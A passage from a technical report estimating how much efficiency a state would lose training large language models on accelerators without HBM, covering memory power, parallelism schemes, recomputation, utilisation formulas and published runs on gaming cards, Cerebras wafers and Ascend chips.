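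The extra memory power may also slow the chip. Large matrix products often push a GPU to its power limit, and the chip then slows its arithmetic units to keep the total, including memory, within that limit. Ujeniya and colleagues saw this in their matrix test, where the H100 slightly outperformed the H200 at the same power limit because the H200's memory drew more power. Above 500 watts, each additional 100 watts made the chips only about 10 percent faster. Diverting 45 watts to memory would therefore reduce speed by 4 or 5 percent without changing the board's power.

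### Two ways to overstate the penalty

Multiplying a chip's peak bandwidth by the energy per bit is a common mistake that overstates the power penalty in pretraining. For an H200 with the 4 pJ penalty, this gives 4.8 TB/s × 8 bits per byte × 4 pJ per bit, or 154 watts, more than three times the 45 watts estimated for pretraining. Using the full 10 pJ per bit for GDDR7 gives 384 watts, over half the board's power, but nobody makes a chip with that much GDDR7 bandwidth. The RTX PRO 6000's memory would draw about 143 watts at its peak of 1.8 TB/s. This is less than the 248 watts measured on the H200 because the RTX PRO 6000 moves much less data.

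Peak bandwidth is a poor guide to how much power memory draws, as measurements by Ujeniya and colleagues show. Their H200 had twice the rated bandwidth of their H100. Its memory drew almost twice as much power in the streaming test, but almost the same amount when the chips ran a vision transformer, a model that processes images.

The other mistake is to count the memory's power twice. The RTX PRO 6000's 600 watts already include its GDDR, so the 2.0 cards needed to match one H200 at equal utilisation draw 1.7 times the power with memory included. Memory transfers should account for only 6 to 11 percentage points of that increase in most cases. The rest probably comes from other differences between the products, such as clock speeds and graphics circuits.

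### Rollouts and larger memories

During rollouts the memory runs close to its peak bandwidth, so the calculation from peak bandwidth is nearly right. Karfakis and colleagues simulated text generation with a 235-billion-parameter model, giving every kind of memory the same bandwidth. When each user had to receive more than 20 tokens per second, the system generated 12 to 15 percent more tokens per joule with HBM than with GDDR7, and 25 to 29 percent more than with LPDDR5X connected through serial links.

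At slower speeds the order reversed, and GPUs with GDDR7 produced up to 2.3 times as many tokens per joule as those with HBM. Below 6 tokens per second, LPDDR5X was the most efficient. The simulated GPUs had 128 gigabytes of GDDR7 or 640 of LPDDR5X but only 40 of HBM, so those with the cheaper memories could process larger batches and share each read of the weights among more texts. Slow generation is often acceptable in reinforcement learning, since no user is waiting for an answer. However, the H200 has more memory than either an RTX PRO 6000 or an Atlas 350, so neither would have this advantage when compared with it one to one.

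### Heat in stacked designs

Stacked conventional DRAM should have the lowest energy per bit of any DRAM, because the data travels a short distance. The 0.88 pJ in the table covers only the interface, and the memory array adds more. Heat is the main difficulty. Greenberg notes that DRAM degrades at around 85°C.

Karfakis and colleagues limited their simulated stacked chip to 250 watts, compared with 400 for the A100, to keep its heat per square millimetre near the A100's. With the A100's arithmetic technology, the stacked chip generated text 1.85 times as fast as the A100 but trained only 1.17 times as fast. At 200 watts, it trained more slowly than the A100. If both chips ran at their power limits, the stacked chip would use about half the energy for the same training, though some of that saving would come from its lower clock speed.

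A state would lose much of this advantage if it had to use an older manufacturing process. On the A100, each FLOP in a matrix product takes 0.70 pJ, and at 290 FLOP per byte the HBM adds 0.13 pJ per FLOP. A process that doubled the energy of arithmetic would therefore add more than five times as much energy as eliminating the HBM's energy use could save.

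## How small memory per device multiplies parallelism and communication

The memory's capacity matters as well as its speed and energy use. The less memory each chip has, the more pieces engineers have to split a large model into. The speed of the links between chips can then matter as much as the speed of the memory.

### What one copy of the model takes up

Developers mostly train in mixed precision, doing most of the arithmetic in 16-bit numbers while keeping a more precise 32-bit copy of the weights. Rajbhandari, Rasley and colleagues (2019) count 16 bytes per parameter in *ZeRO*. The 16-bit weight takes 2 bytes, and so does its gradient, which the backward pass computes to determine how the weight should change. The 32-bit copy takes 4 more, and the Adam optimiser keeps two running averages computed from past gradients, at 4 bytes each.

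Other systems need slightly more or less. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) lists 7,290 gigabytes for Llama 3 405B, or 18 bytes per parameter, because it counts gradients at 4 bytes. Storing Adam's averages in 16 bits reduces the total to 14 bytes per parameter.

At 16 bytes per parameter, a model with a trillion parameters needs 16 terabytes of memory. Chips can't use all their memory for this, because some goes to temporary buffers and some ends up in gaps too small to use. In extreme cases, Rajbhandari and colleagues saw runs fail with over 30 percent of the memory still free. The table assumes 70 percent is usable.

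| Device | Memory | Devices for 1 trillion parameters | Devices for 70 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H200 (HBM) | 141 GB | 162 | 11 |
| Huawei Atlas 350 | 112 GB | 204 | 14 |
| Nvidia RTX PRO 6000 | 96 GB | 238 | 17 |
| Cerebras WSE-3, SRAM only | 44 GB | 519 | 36 |
| Nvidia RTX 5090 | 32 GB | 714 | 50 |
| One die with 440 MB of SRAM, as in Tesla's Dojo | 0.44 GB | 52,000 | 3,600 |

The 70-billion column fits the treaty target, since a dense model of that size reaches 10^24 FLOP after about 2.4 trillion tokens.

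The graphics-card clusters have plenty of memory in total, but each copy of the trillion-parameter model has to be spread over hundreds of cards. At 40 percent utilisation, the frontier target needs about 287,000 RTX PRO 6000s, which together could hold over a thousand copies. With SRAM alone, each copy would be spread over tens of thousands of dies, and almost every step would depend on the links between them.

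The table leaves out activations, the intermediate results that the forward pass stores for the backward pass. Korthikanti, Casper and colleagues (2022), in *Reducing Activation Recomputation in Large Transformer Models*, derive a formula for a standard layer:

bytes per layer = tokens × width × (34 + 5 × attention heads × sequence length / width)

Width is the number of values that represent each token. The second term in the brackets comes from attention, and FlashAttention removes it by recalculating the attention values instead of storing them. A model with the dimensions of Llama 3 70B has 80 layers and a width of 8,192. With FlashAttention, one sequence of 4,096 tokens produces about 91 gigabytes of activations, nearly enough to fill the memory of an RTX PRO 6000.

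Activations can take up more memory than everything else combined. The Megatron Core paper estimates that training the mixture-of-experts model DeepSeek-V3 on 256 GPUs would take 199.5 gigabytes per GPU without memory-saving techniques, including 131 gigabytes for activations.

### Splitting each layer

Tensor parallelism divides every weight matrix among *t* chips. Each chip holds some columns of a layer's first matrix and the matching rows of the second. It multiplies the tokens by its columns, applies the activation function, and multiplies the result by its rows, all without data from the other chips. Each chip then has a partial sum, and the chips must add these together before the next step.

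This addition is an all-reduce, an exchange that ends with every chip holding the total. According to *Placement Semantics for Distributed Deep Learning* (2026), each chip has to send 2 × (*t* − 1)/*t* times the size of the data. Narayanan, Shoeybi and colleagues (2021), in *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM*, count four all-reduces per layer, two in each direction. In BF16, this gives

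bytes sent per chip and layer = 16 × tokens × width × (*t* − 1)/*t*

In return, each chip stores only 1/*t* of the weights, gradients and optimiser data. Korthikanti and colleagues also divide the sequence, which reduces activation memory by the same factor without adding traffic.

A standard layer has about 12 × width² weights, so it requires 72 × tokens × width² FLOP, which are also divided among the chips. The table compares arithmetic time at peak speed with communication time for 4,096 tokens and eight chips. The two-way link speed is 900 gigabytes per second for the H200's NVLink and 128 for the RTX PRO 6000's PCIe link, and each chip can send at half that speed.

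| Layer width | Chips and link | Arithmetic | Communication | Communication as share of arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,192 (about 70 billion parameters) | H200, 450 GB/s each way | 2.5 ms | 1.0 ms | 42% |
| 8,192 | RTX PRO 6000, 64 GB/s each way | 4.9 ms | 7.3 ms | 149% |
| 25,600 (about 1 trillion parameters) | H200, 450 GB/s each way | 24.4 ms | 3.3 ms | 13% |
| 25,600 | RTX PRO 6000, 64 GB/s each way | 48.0 ms | 22.9 ms | 48% |

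On the narrower layer, the graphics cards would spend more time sending data than calculating. Wider layers reduce this imbalance because arithmetic grows with the square of the width, while traffic grows only linearly. Splitting a layer between fewer cards also helps. With two RTX PRO 6000s instead of eight, communication time on the narrower layer falls to 21 percent of calculation time.

Measurements support this pattern. *Zorse* (Guo, Daudjee and colleagues, 2025) compared tensor and data parallelism on several types of eight-GPU cloud servers. Tensor parallelism roughly matched data parallelism's chip utilization only on the server whose A100s had Nvidia's fast switched links. When Rajbhandari and colleagues split a tensor-parallel model across two servers, it ran at under 5 percent of peak speed.

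But a chip without HBM can have fast links. If the Atlas 350 had the 1,000 gigabytes per second each way that Xu announced for the 950PR, an eight-way split of the narrower layer would add only about 7 percent. The slow links on Nvidia's graphics cards are therefore a product restriction, and HBM controls do not affect them.

### Splitting between layers

Pipeline parallelism gives each group of chips a few consecutive layers. Chips send data only where one group's layers end and the next group's begin, so traffic is far lower. In the forward pass, each group sends 2 × tokens × width bytes to the next, and the backward pass returns the same amount.

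If eight RTX PRO 6000s each hold ten layers of the 70-billion-parameter model, a pipeline stage takes 393 milliseconds at peak speed to process 4,096 tokens and about 2 milliseconds to send the results. With an eight-way tensor split, the GPUs would spend longer communicating than calculating. For this reason, *MEPipe* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2025) considers pipeline parallelism necessary on cheap accelerators with slow links.

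The drawback is idle time. Later stages have nothing to do until the first results reach them, and early stages finish the forward pass long before the gradients come back. Engineers reduce the wait by dividing the batch into *m* microbatches and sending them through one after another. With *p* stages,

idle share of the time = (*p* − 1)/(*m* + *p* − 1)

Eight stages are idle 33 percent of the time with 14 microbatches and 10 percent of the time with 64. Narayanan and colleagues reduce this further by interleaving, in which each chip holds several separate chunks of layers. With *v* chunks, *m* in the formula becomes *v* × *m*, but traffic also grows by a factor of *v*. With 14 microbatches, five chunks would reduce the idle share from 33 to 9 percent and increase communication from about 0.5 to 2.7 percent of the arithmetic, which even PCIe can handle.

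Pipelining over *p* stages divides the weights, gradients and optimiser data by *p*, but not the activations. Korthikanti and colleagues explain that the first stage has to start on *p* microbatches before the first gradients return. It has 1/*p* of the layers but stores activations for *p* microbatches, so it holds as much activation data as if it had every layer and one microbatch. Adding stages therefore doesn't reduce the 91 gigabytes in the example above.

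Newer schedules can nearly eliminate the idle time by filling it with delayed work from the backward pass. But *OPTPIPE* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) notes that these schedules keep activations for longer and need a lot of memory, which small cards lack.

### Copies of the model and the limit on batch size

Data parallelism runs *d* copies of the model on different parts of the batch and averages their gradients at the end of each step. With 16-bit gradients, each chip sends about 4 bytes per step for each parameter it holds. The basic version saves no memory, because every copy stores the full weights, gradients and optimizer state.

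Rajbhandari and colleagues found that most of this duplication is unnecessary and divided the stored data among the copies in three stages. Dividing only the optimiser data cuts the memory from 16 bytes per parameter to 4 + 12/*d*. Dividing the gradients as well cuts it to 2 + 14/*d*. Neither stage adds traffic. Each chip receives the summed gradients for only its own share of the weights, updates those weights and sends them to the other chips, and these two transfers together move as much data as an all-reduce. Dividing the weights too leaves only 16/*d* bytes per parameter but raises the traffic by half, because the chips must collect the weights again for each pass.

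That last method, called ZeRO-3 or fully sharded data parallelism, seems well suited to small memories, but it needs a lot of network bandwidth. Each chip sends or receives about 6 bytes for every parameter in the model and does 6 FLOP per parameter for each of its tokens. It therefore does about one FLOP per byte of traffic for each token it processes between collections. At 50 gigabytes per second, a common speed for links between servers, an RTX PRO 6000 needs about 10,000 tokens before its arithmetic takes as long as the traffic. An H200 on the same link would need twice as many because it calculates faster.

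Narayanan and colleagues tested ZeRO-3 on a 175-billion-parameter model with a fixed batch size. When they went from 384 to 1,536 GPUs, ZeRO-3's speed fell from 144 to 44 trillion operations per second per GPU, while the speed of a mix of tensor, pipeline and data parallelism fell only from 153 to 141. *Scaling Large Language Model Training on Frontier with Low-Bandwidth Partitioning* (2025) also finds ZeRO-3 inefficient with slow links or small batches. Guo and colleagues point out that combining it with a pipeline makes it even less efficient, because the chips have to collect the weights again for every microbatch. With a pipeline, dividing only the optimiser data works better.

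Larger batches would solve most of these problems, but their useful size is limited. Past a critical batch size, according to earlier work that Rajbhandari and colleagues cite, learning slows and the run needs more tokens to get the same result. The batch also has to be split among the *d* copies to fill their pipelines. With *B* sequences, each copy gets *B*/*d*, so *m* can't exceed *B*/*d* if each microbatch is one sequence.

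Combining this with the formula for idle time gives a simple rule for *n* chips in long pipelines:

idle time / working time ≈ *n*/(*v* × *B* × *t*)

Replacing H200s with PCIe cards increases idle time because it requires more chips and reduces tensor parallelism. Suppose a developer accepts idle time equal to a quarter of working time and uses four chunks per chip. With eight-way tensor parallelism, 146,000 H200s would need about 18,000 sequences per batch, or 75 million tokens at 4,096 tokens per sequence. With no tensor parallelism, 287,000 RTX PRO 6000s would need 1.2 billion tokens per batch.

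For comparison, the trillion-parameter benchmark by Narayanan and colleagues used batches of 6 million tokens, and Megatron Core's setup for DeepSeek-V3 uses 34 million. The best batch size for a frontier run may be larger, but 1.2 billion tokens is probably far past the useful limit. A developer with these cards could use eight-way tensor parallelism over PCIe, which would reduce the batch to about 150 million tokens but add as much as 48 percent to the arithmetic time on the widest layers. Another option is to send each sequence through the pipeline in slices, as Sun and colleagues do. Eight slices per sequence would also reduce the batch to about 150 million tokens, and each slice needs less activation memory.

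The limit is much less severe at the treaty target. About 574 RTX PRO 6000s can train 72 copies of the 70-billion-parameter model, each split across an eight-stage pipeline. A batch of 1,024 sequences (4.2 million tokens) gives each copy 14 microbatches. With five chunks of the model on each card, the pipelines are idle only 9 percent of the time.

### Spreading out the experts

In expert parallelism, each chip holds a few whole experts of a mixture-of-experts model, and the chips send every token to its chosen experts and back. Splitting the experts this way divides the memory for their weights by the number of chips in the group, but leaves the memory for activations roughly unchanged.

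Each layer needs two of these exchanges in the forward pass and two in the backward pass. If every token goes to *k* experts, each exchange sends up to 2 × tokens × width × *k* bytes per chip. DeepSeek-V3 has a width of 7,168 and uses 8 of 256 experts per token, so 4,096 tokens need up to 470 megabytes, which takes 9.4 milliseconds to send at 50 gigabytes per second. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* reports measured times of 9.2 milliseconds for sending the tokens out among 64 H100s in several servers and 0.9 milliseconds among 64 of Nvidia's newer GB200s, all joined by fast links.

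Four exchanges at the slower speed take about 38 milliseconds, while an RTX PRO 6000 running at peak speed would need roughly 30 milliseconds for the layer's arithmetic. Before tuning, such exchanges took 40 to 60 percent of training time on H100s and around 20 percent on GB200s.

Good software can hide most of this communication. On H100s, overlapping the exchanges with arithmetic for other microbatches left less than 5 percent of the time exposed, but reserving part of each chip for the traffic made matrix products about 20 percent less efficient. The tuned system reached 368 trillion operations per second per H100 and 1,048 trillion per GB200. Both are about a fifth of the chip's peak 8-bit speed, so the H100s used their arithmetic capacity about as well as the GB200s despite slow links between servers.

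The overlap needs spare memory for extra buffers, though, and H100s have only 80 gigabytes. To make room, the engineers used 8-bit numbers, eight pipeline stages and two-way tensor parallelism outside the experts. The GB200, with 192 gigabytes, needed only four stages and no tensor parallelism. An RTX PRO 6000 or an Atlas 350 has more memory than an H100, so methods that fit in the H100's memory should also fit in theirs. Fitting them on an RTX 5090, which has less memory, would be much harder.

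### Trading time for capacity

If the activations don't fit, the software can discard them and recalculate them during the backward pass. Full recomputation keeps only each layer's input, which cuts the stored data per layer from 34 × tokens × width bytes to 2 × tokens × width bytes. For the 70-billion-parameter model, this reduces the 91 gigabytes to about 5, plus working space for one layer.

Recomputing activations requires an extra forward pass, which adds a third more arithmetic. Korthikanti and colleagues measured a 30 to 40 percent increase in training time. The extra operations don't count as useful training FLOP, so utilisation falls even though the chip is just as busy. In mixture-of-experts models, recomputing the experts also repeats the exchange of tokens between devices.

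Selective recomputation adds much less computing. Korthikanti and colleagues recalculated only the attention step, which takes a lot of memory but little arithmetic. For GPT-3, this saved 70 percent of the activation memory for 2.7 percent more FLOP. Developers who use FlashAttention already have most of this saving, so the 91 gigabytes already reflects it. Megatron Core recalculates a few other steps that need little arithmetic, which saves 42 of DeepSeek-V3's 131 gigabytes for less than 5 percent more computing. It saves another 26 gigabytes with no extra computing by changing the order of two operations.

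Offloading moves data to the host computer's memory, which is ordinary DRAM, and brings it back when the chip needs it. A state without HBM could still buy a lot of host memory, but the PCIe link limits how fast the chips can use it. *Efficient Training on Multiple Consumer GPUs with RoundPipe* (Luo, Gao and colleagues, 2026) found that an RTX 4090, the gaming card before the RTX 5090, could recalculate a layer's activations 2.4 to 5.8 times as fast as reload them. Li and colleagues add that on some servers two GPUs share one PCIe switch, so they can't offload independently.

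Weights are better suited to offloading because the chip can use them for many tokens each time it loads them. As with ZeRO-3, the arithmetic intensity equals the number of tokens per load, so an RTX PRO 6000 loading weights at 64 gigabytes per second needs about 7,900 tokens per load to keep its arithmetic units busy. RoundPipe stores the weights in host memory and sends each group of layers to whichever card is free, which avoids much of the idle time of a normal pipeline.

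Training uses optimiser data only once per step, so the data can stay off the chip most of the time. On GB200s, Megatron Core frees 15 to 20 gigabytes this way and adds 0.1 to 0.2 seconds to each step, but those chips have an unusually fast link to the host. In a large cluster, dividing the optimiser data among the copies of the model works nearly as well. With 72 copies, each RTX PRO 6000 in the treaty example holds only 1.5 gigabytes of it.

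### Streaming weights to a wafer

The Cerebras system stores all the weights and optimiser data in cabinets outside the wafer and streams the weights to the wafer one layer at a time. In the backward pass, the layers arrive in reverse order, and the wafer sends their gradients back to the cabinets, which update the weights.

The wafer's 44 gigabytes of SRAM therefore limit how many tokens it can process at once, but not the size of the model. No layer has to span several wafers, so tensor and pipeline parallelism are unnecessary, and extra wafers process other parts of the batch.

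With full recomputation, the 70-billion-parameter model must store 1.3 megabytes of layer inputs per token. If 70 percent of the SRAM is available for them, the wafer can hold the inputs for about 23,500 tokens. It then does 23,500 FLOP for each byte that enters or leaves, so a useful speed of 10 quadrillion FLOP per second would need about 430 gigabytes per second of outside bandwidth. About nine ordinary 50-gigabyte-per-second network links could supply this, and it is less than a tenth of the H200's memory bandwidth.

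For the trillion-parameter model, the wafer could hold only about 4,700 tokens, and the same speed would need 2.1 terabytes per second of bandwidth. The method also depends on a lot of SRAM close to a lot of arithmetic. A cluster of ordinary dies with a few hundred megabytes each would have to split every large layer among several dies, so traffic that stays on the wafer would have to cross links between chips.

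### From memory size and link speed to utilisation

These costs can be combined into one estimate:

utilisation = 1 / {[(1 + *r*)/*k* + *c*] × (1 + *i*)}

Here *k* is the share of peak speed that a chip reaches while it is calculating, including waits for its own memory. The extra arithmetic for recomputation is *r*, as a share of the useful arithmetic. Communication that the software can't hide is *c*, as a share of the arithmetic time at peak speed, and *i* is idle time divided by working time. The steps are as follows:

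1. Multiply the memory size by 0.7 to get the usable memory.
2. Choose the smallest *t* and *p* for which the weights and gradients fit, at 4 bytes per parameter, along with a share of the optimiser data. Keep *t* low if the link is slow.
3. Add the activations, and recompute as many layers as necessary to fit them into the remaining space. Recomputing every layer makes *r* about 0.33.
4. Calculate *c* from the traffic formulas and the one-way link speed.
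5. Divide the batch among the copies to get *m*, and set *i* to (*p* − 1)/(*v* × *m*).
6. Try other layouts and keep the best. If the result requires more chips, repeat the calculation with the larger number.

The table applies this to the 70-billion-parameter model at the treaty target, with 1,024 sequences per batch. A *k* of 0.60 gives the H200 54 percent, matching the best H100 benchmarks from Patel and Nishball. The RTX PRO 6000's slower memory lowers its *k* by 7 percent. The estimate assumes that all three clusters fully overlap the exchange of gradients with other work.

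| | H200 | RTX PRO 6000 | RTX 5090 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layout of one copy | 4-way tensor | 8 pipeline stages | 2-way tensor, 10 stages |
| Recomputation (*r*) | 0 | 0.26 | 0.33 |
| Exposed communication (*c*) | 0.18 | 0.03 | 0.32 |
| Idle time (*i*) | 0 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| Utilisation from the formula | 54% | 40% | 37% |
| Scaled to the 40% reference | 40% | 30% | 27% |
| Chips to replace one H200 | 1 | 2.7 | 7.0 |

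The scaled row allows for losses that the formula leaves out, such as failures and uneven work. For example, Wang, Cai and colleagues (2025) found in *WLB-LLM* that the slowest GPU in an 8,000-GPU job at Meta took 1.44 times as long as the others, which all had to wait for it. Scaling assumes that such losses are proportionally the same on every cluster, which may understate them on clusters with more cards. Still, the results for the graphics cards are not far from the 35 percent that Sun and colleagues report for a smaller model on 64 RTX 4090s.

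The RTX PRO 6000's smaller memory and slower link together raise its chip ratio from about 2.1, which already accounts for its lower memory bandwidth, to 2.7. Most of that increase comes from the link. With a link as fast as the H200's, at 450 gigabytes per second each way, the card could split each layer among eight chips, store all its activations and avoid the pipeline. Its utilisation would rise to 37 percent after scaling, and the chip ratio would fall back to 2.1. A state designing its own GDDR accelerator could include such a link.

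## Checking the assumptions against training runs on such hardware

The utilisation estimates of 30 percent for the RTX PRO 6000 and 27 percent for the RTX 5090 come from a formula, so they need checking against real training. Several groups have trained language models without HBM and published their measurements. The clusters and models were small, but at that scale graphics cards achieved higher utilisation than the formula predicts.

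### Timing tests on 64 gaming cards

Sun and colleagues tested their MEPipe system on 64 RTX 4090s in eight servers. Each card has 24 gigabytes of GDDR and only a PCIe link. The tests used versions of Meta's Llama 2 with 7, 13 and 34 billion parameters, in 16-bit precision.

MEPipe is a pipeline system for cards with little memory. It cuts each sequence into slices, whereas an ordinary pipeline stores activations for whole sequences. This works because each token in a language model depends only on the tokens before it. The first stage can process the first quarter of a text, pass it on, and start on the second quarter while the next stage processes the first quarter. Each stage keeps the attention data from earlier slices because later slices need it.

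An older system, TeraPipe, also used slices, but it finished the forward pass for the whole batch before starting the backward pass, so it had to store everything at once. MEPipe starts the backward pass much earlier and then alternates between the two, so each backward slice frees the memory that a forward slice took up. With *p* stages and *s* slices, the first stage stores at most

(*p* + *s* − 1)/(*p* × *s*)

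of the activations that the whole model produces for one sequence. For the 13-billion-parameter model, Sun and colleagues used eight stages and four slices, which gives 34 percent. An ordinary pipeline would store 100 percent.

Slices also reduce idle time, because four slices per sequence have the same effect as four times as many microbatches. MEPipe fills some of the remaining gaps by postponing the weight gradients, which no other stage needs, and this made training 9.4 percent faster. But short slices use the arithmetic units less efficiently, and layers ran 12.6 percent slower with eight slices than with whole sequences.

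Sun and colleagues then ran the same models on 32 A100s, which have HBM and fast links. Speeds are in trillions of operations per second.

| Model | Step time, 64 RTX 4090s | Step time, 32 A100s | Speed per RTX 4090 | Speed per A100 | RTX 4090s per A100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 3.17 s | 3.22 s | 111.7 | 220.4 | 1.97 |
| 13 billion | 5.85 s | 6.13 s | 116.0 | 221.4 | 1.91 |
| 34 billion | 17.04 s | 16.17 s | 101.5 | 213.9 | 2.11 |

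About two RTX 4090s did the work of one A100. In October 2024 a server with eight RTX 4090s cost a fifth as much as one with eight A100s, so Sun and colleagues call their cluster 2.5 times as cost-effective. That figure includes only the price of the servers. It is also weak evidence about the effect of memory, because the A100 is an older chip made with an older manufacturing process.

Their headline utilisation of 35 percent, by contrast, is misleadingly low. It divides 116 trillion operations per second by the card's rated speed of 330 trillion, which applies when the card adds up results in 16-bit precision. The tests used 32-bit addition, which Nvidia limits to half speed on gaming cards. The card reached 70 percent of the resulting limit of 165 trillion, almost the same as the A100's 71 percent. Even these figures are slightly high, because they count the attention arithmetic in full.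 The simple formula of 6 × parameters × tokens gives about 104 trillion operations per second, or 63 percent of the limit.

The estimates for the newer cards use the 32-bit limit, so the fair comparison is with 63 to 70 percent. The 35 percent figure looked close to the estimates only because it used a different convention.

At their 32-bit limits, 1.89 RTX 4090s match one A100. The measured ratio for the 13-billion-parameter model was 1.91, so GDDR, small memory and slow links together increased the number of cards needed by about 1 percent. The increase was 4 percent for the smallest model and 12 percent for the largest, which needed 16 stages and 16 slices to fit. The roofline model predicts little loss from memory bandwidth here, because two RTX 4090s together have about as much bandwidth as one A100.

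These were timing tests, though. Each ran for 100 steps, of which only the last ten counted, and none produced a finished model. To imitate larger clusters, Sun and colleagues cut the batch from 128 sequences to 32, which gives each card the share it would get in a cluster of 2,048. This raises the pipelines' idle share from 10 to 30 percent by the idle-time formula, before the postponed gradients fill some of it. The test reproduces the shortage of sequences in a large cluster, but not the traffic or the failures.

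### A complete run on up to 96 cards

Puro-2B, the model that Luo and colleagues trained on RTX 5090s, is better evidence because they completed the run. They trained the model, which has about 2 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens in 17.6 days, at a compute cost of under $6,900 by their accounting. On their set of 15 benchmarks, it beat Alibaba's Qwen2-1.5B and came close to Qwen2.5-1.5B.

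The run also tested whether low precision harms learning on these cards. In smaller trial runs, FP8 lowered quality as much as losing about 2 percent of the compute would, but it saved a far larger percentage of the training time.

The first phase ran on 24 cards at 238 trillion operations per second each, or 73 percent of their mixed-precision peak. The second phase ran on 96 cards at 192 trillion each, or 59 percent. Quadrupling the number of cards therefore reduced the speed per card by 19 percent.

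Part of this fall comes from a longer pipeline. Each copy of the model went from two stages to four, and the number of copies went from 12 to 24, while the batch stayed at 1,536 sequences. If each microbatch still held two sequences, the share of time the cards sat idle in the pipeline rose from 1.5 to 8.6 percent, which explains a little over a third of the fall. Luo and colleagues attribute the rest mainly to the exchange of gradients. A step took about 13 seconds on 24 cards but only 4 seconds on 96, which left much less time to overlap the exchange with computation.

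The speeds in both phases depend on changes that Luo and colleagues made to Nvidia's software, which normally limits direct communication between gaming cards. They say the same recipe works with the standard software, but with less bandwidth between servers.

A 2-billion-parameter model is also an easy case. One copy fits on two cards, so the team never had to split a layer between cards. They still had to balance the load, because the final step that converts the model's output into words takes as much computing as several ordinary layers. In the first phase, they gave one card 18 layers and the other 10. They warn that a larger model or cluster would need a new design for communication and memory, and they make no claim about how their results would scale.

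The run used about 1.7 × 10^22 FLOP, a sixtieth of the treaty target and a thirty-thousandth of the frontier target.

### Fine-tuning on a single server

A different team, led by Yibin Luo, built RoundPipe, the system that keeps the weights in host memory. They tested it on one server with eight RTX 4090 gaming cards, where it reached at least 76 percent of the speed of existing training systems on eight A800s, a version of the A100 for the Chinese market. The models had 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, except for one of 235 billion, which they trained with LoRA, a method that adjusts a small set of added weights and leaves the original weights unchanged.

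This result is surprisingly good, since the RTX 4090's 32-bit limit is only 53 percent of the A800's peak. One likely reason is that every system in the test had to recompute its activations, which an A800, with its 80 gigabytes of memory, could often have avoided. Some of the 76 percent also reflects better software on the gaming cards, since RoundPipe was up to 1.47 times as fast as the existing systems when both ran on A800s.

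RoundPipe's tests cover fine-tuning, which adjusts an already trained model. Full fine-tuning uses much the same arithmetic as pretraining, so the speeds are relevant. But the tests used a single server, so they don't include the exchange of gradients between servers that slowed Puro-2B. Luo and colleagues describe two ways to extend RoundPipe to several servers but did not test either. They also measured speed over only ten steps, too few to show whether a run of several months would stay stable.

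The method also needs a lot of ordinary memory. RoundPipe uses about 20 bytes of host memory per parameter, and its 32-billion-parameter test peaked at 752 of the server's 800 gigabytes. A 70-billion-parameter model would need about 1.4 terabytes in each server, which is expensive but possible and requires no HBM.

### Training on Cerebras wafers

Cerebras has shown that a machine based on SRAM can train a language model from scratch. In 2023 the company released Cerebras-GPT, a family of models trained using 16 of its second-generation machines. The largest has 13 billion parameters and was trained on about 257 billion tokens. Jais, an Arabic and English model that Cerebras built with partners in Abu Dhabi the same year, is the same size and was trained on 395 billion tokens.

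These runs took about 2 × 10^22 and 3 × 10^22 FLOP by the usual formula. Both are larger than the Puro-2B run but only 2 to 3 percent of the treaty target.

These runs support the claim that streaming weights from external memory works in practice, at least at this size. They don't give a utilisation figure comparable with the others, because the machines' advertised speed doesn't seem to be for dense computation. The time a machine takes to process a given number of tokens would be a better basis for a cost estimate, because it doesn't depend on a peak speed figure.

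### Ascend chips and the cost of immature software

Nobody seems to have published a training run on Huawei's Ascend 950PR. Huawei recommends the 950DT for training, so most buyers have little reason to train on the 950PR. A shortage of 950PRs isn't the reason, since Epoch AI cites a plan to ship 750,000 in 2026. The best evidence comes from older Ascend chips, which have HBM.

The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek, the Chinese company behind the R1 model, tried to train a successor on Huawei's Ascend chips but ran into persistent technical problems and could not complete a successful run, even after Huawei sent engineers to help. DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips for training and used the Ascend chips for inference.

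The account relies on unnamed sources and doesn't trace the failure to one cause. People in the industry blamed unstable chips, slow links and poor software. The Ascend chips of that time had HBM, so HBM alone was not enough to make them usable for this run. Because DeepSeek could not use them, its penalty was effectively infinite for at least a few months.

Later work suggests that such problems can be fixed. The *SLAI T-Rex* project's software improvements raised utilisation on the Ascend 910C from 12 to 34 percent, a factor of 2.8 with the same chip and memory. The 950PR's slower memory should make training take 1.3 to 1.6 times as long as on the 950DT. Inefficient software can therefore slow a Chinese programme more than the loss of HBM does, though engineers can reduce the software penalty over time, while the memory penalty mostly remains.

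Epoch AI also expects Huawei's chips to trail Nvidia's by more in practice than their specifications suggest, because CANN, Huawei's software for programming them, is far less mature than Nvidia's CUDA. A state would have to pay for improving the software before or during its secret run, though it could benefit from what Chinese companies do openly in the meantime.

### From a hundred cards to hundreds of thousands

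The treaty target, a model of 70 billion parameters, is not far beyond the scale these results cover. It is about twice the size of the largest model that Sun and colleagues timed. Training it would need about 790 RTX PRO 6000s at the estimated utilisation, eight times as many cards as Puro-2B used.

None of these tests used the RTX PRO 6000, however. High utilisation on a gaming card doesn't directly imply high utilisation on the RTX PRO 6000, which calculates faster but has the same memory bandwidth and the same kind of link.

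MEPipe's slices would still help the RTX PRO 6000, by removing the need to recompute activations. The earlier estimate assumed that the card had to recompute most of them, which added 26 percent to the arithmetic. With eight stages and eight slices, the first stage would need to store only 23 percent of a sequence's 91 gigabytes of activations, or about 21 gigabytes. Those activations, 35 gigabytes of weights and gradients, and a small share of the optimiser data would all fit in the card's usable 67 gigabytes.

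If the slices slow the arithmetic by 12.6 percent, as they did in the tests, and the pipelines are idle for 6 percent of the working time, the formula gives 46 percent utilisation instead of 40. Scaled to the reference as before, this is 34 percent instead of 30, and the number of cards needed to replace one H200 falls from 2.7 to 2.3.

The Puro-2B run also gives a reason to lower the estimate. The formula assumes that the whole gradient exchange overlaps with other work. In the treaty example, each server holds one copy of the model and must send about 280 gigabytes per step. Luo and colleagues' servers can each send at most 50 gigabytes per second, so the exchange would take 5.6 seconds of a step that otherwise lasts about 15. If none of it overlapped with other work, utilisation would drop from 34 to 25 percent. In their tests across three servers, the exchange ran at only about 20 gigabytes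 per second, which would reduce utilisation further. A treaty-breaker would want several times as much network capacity per server.

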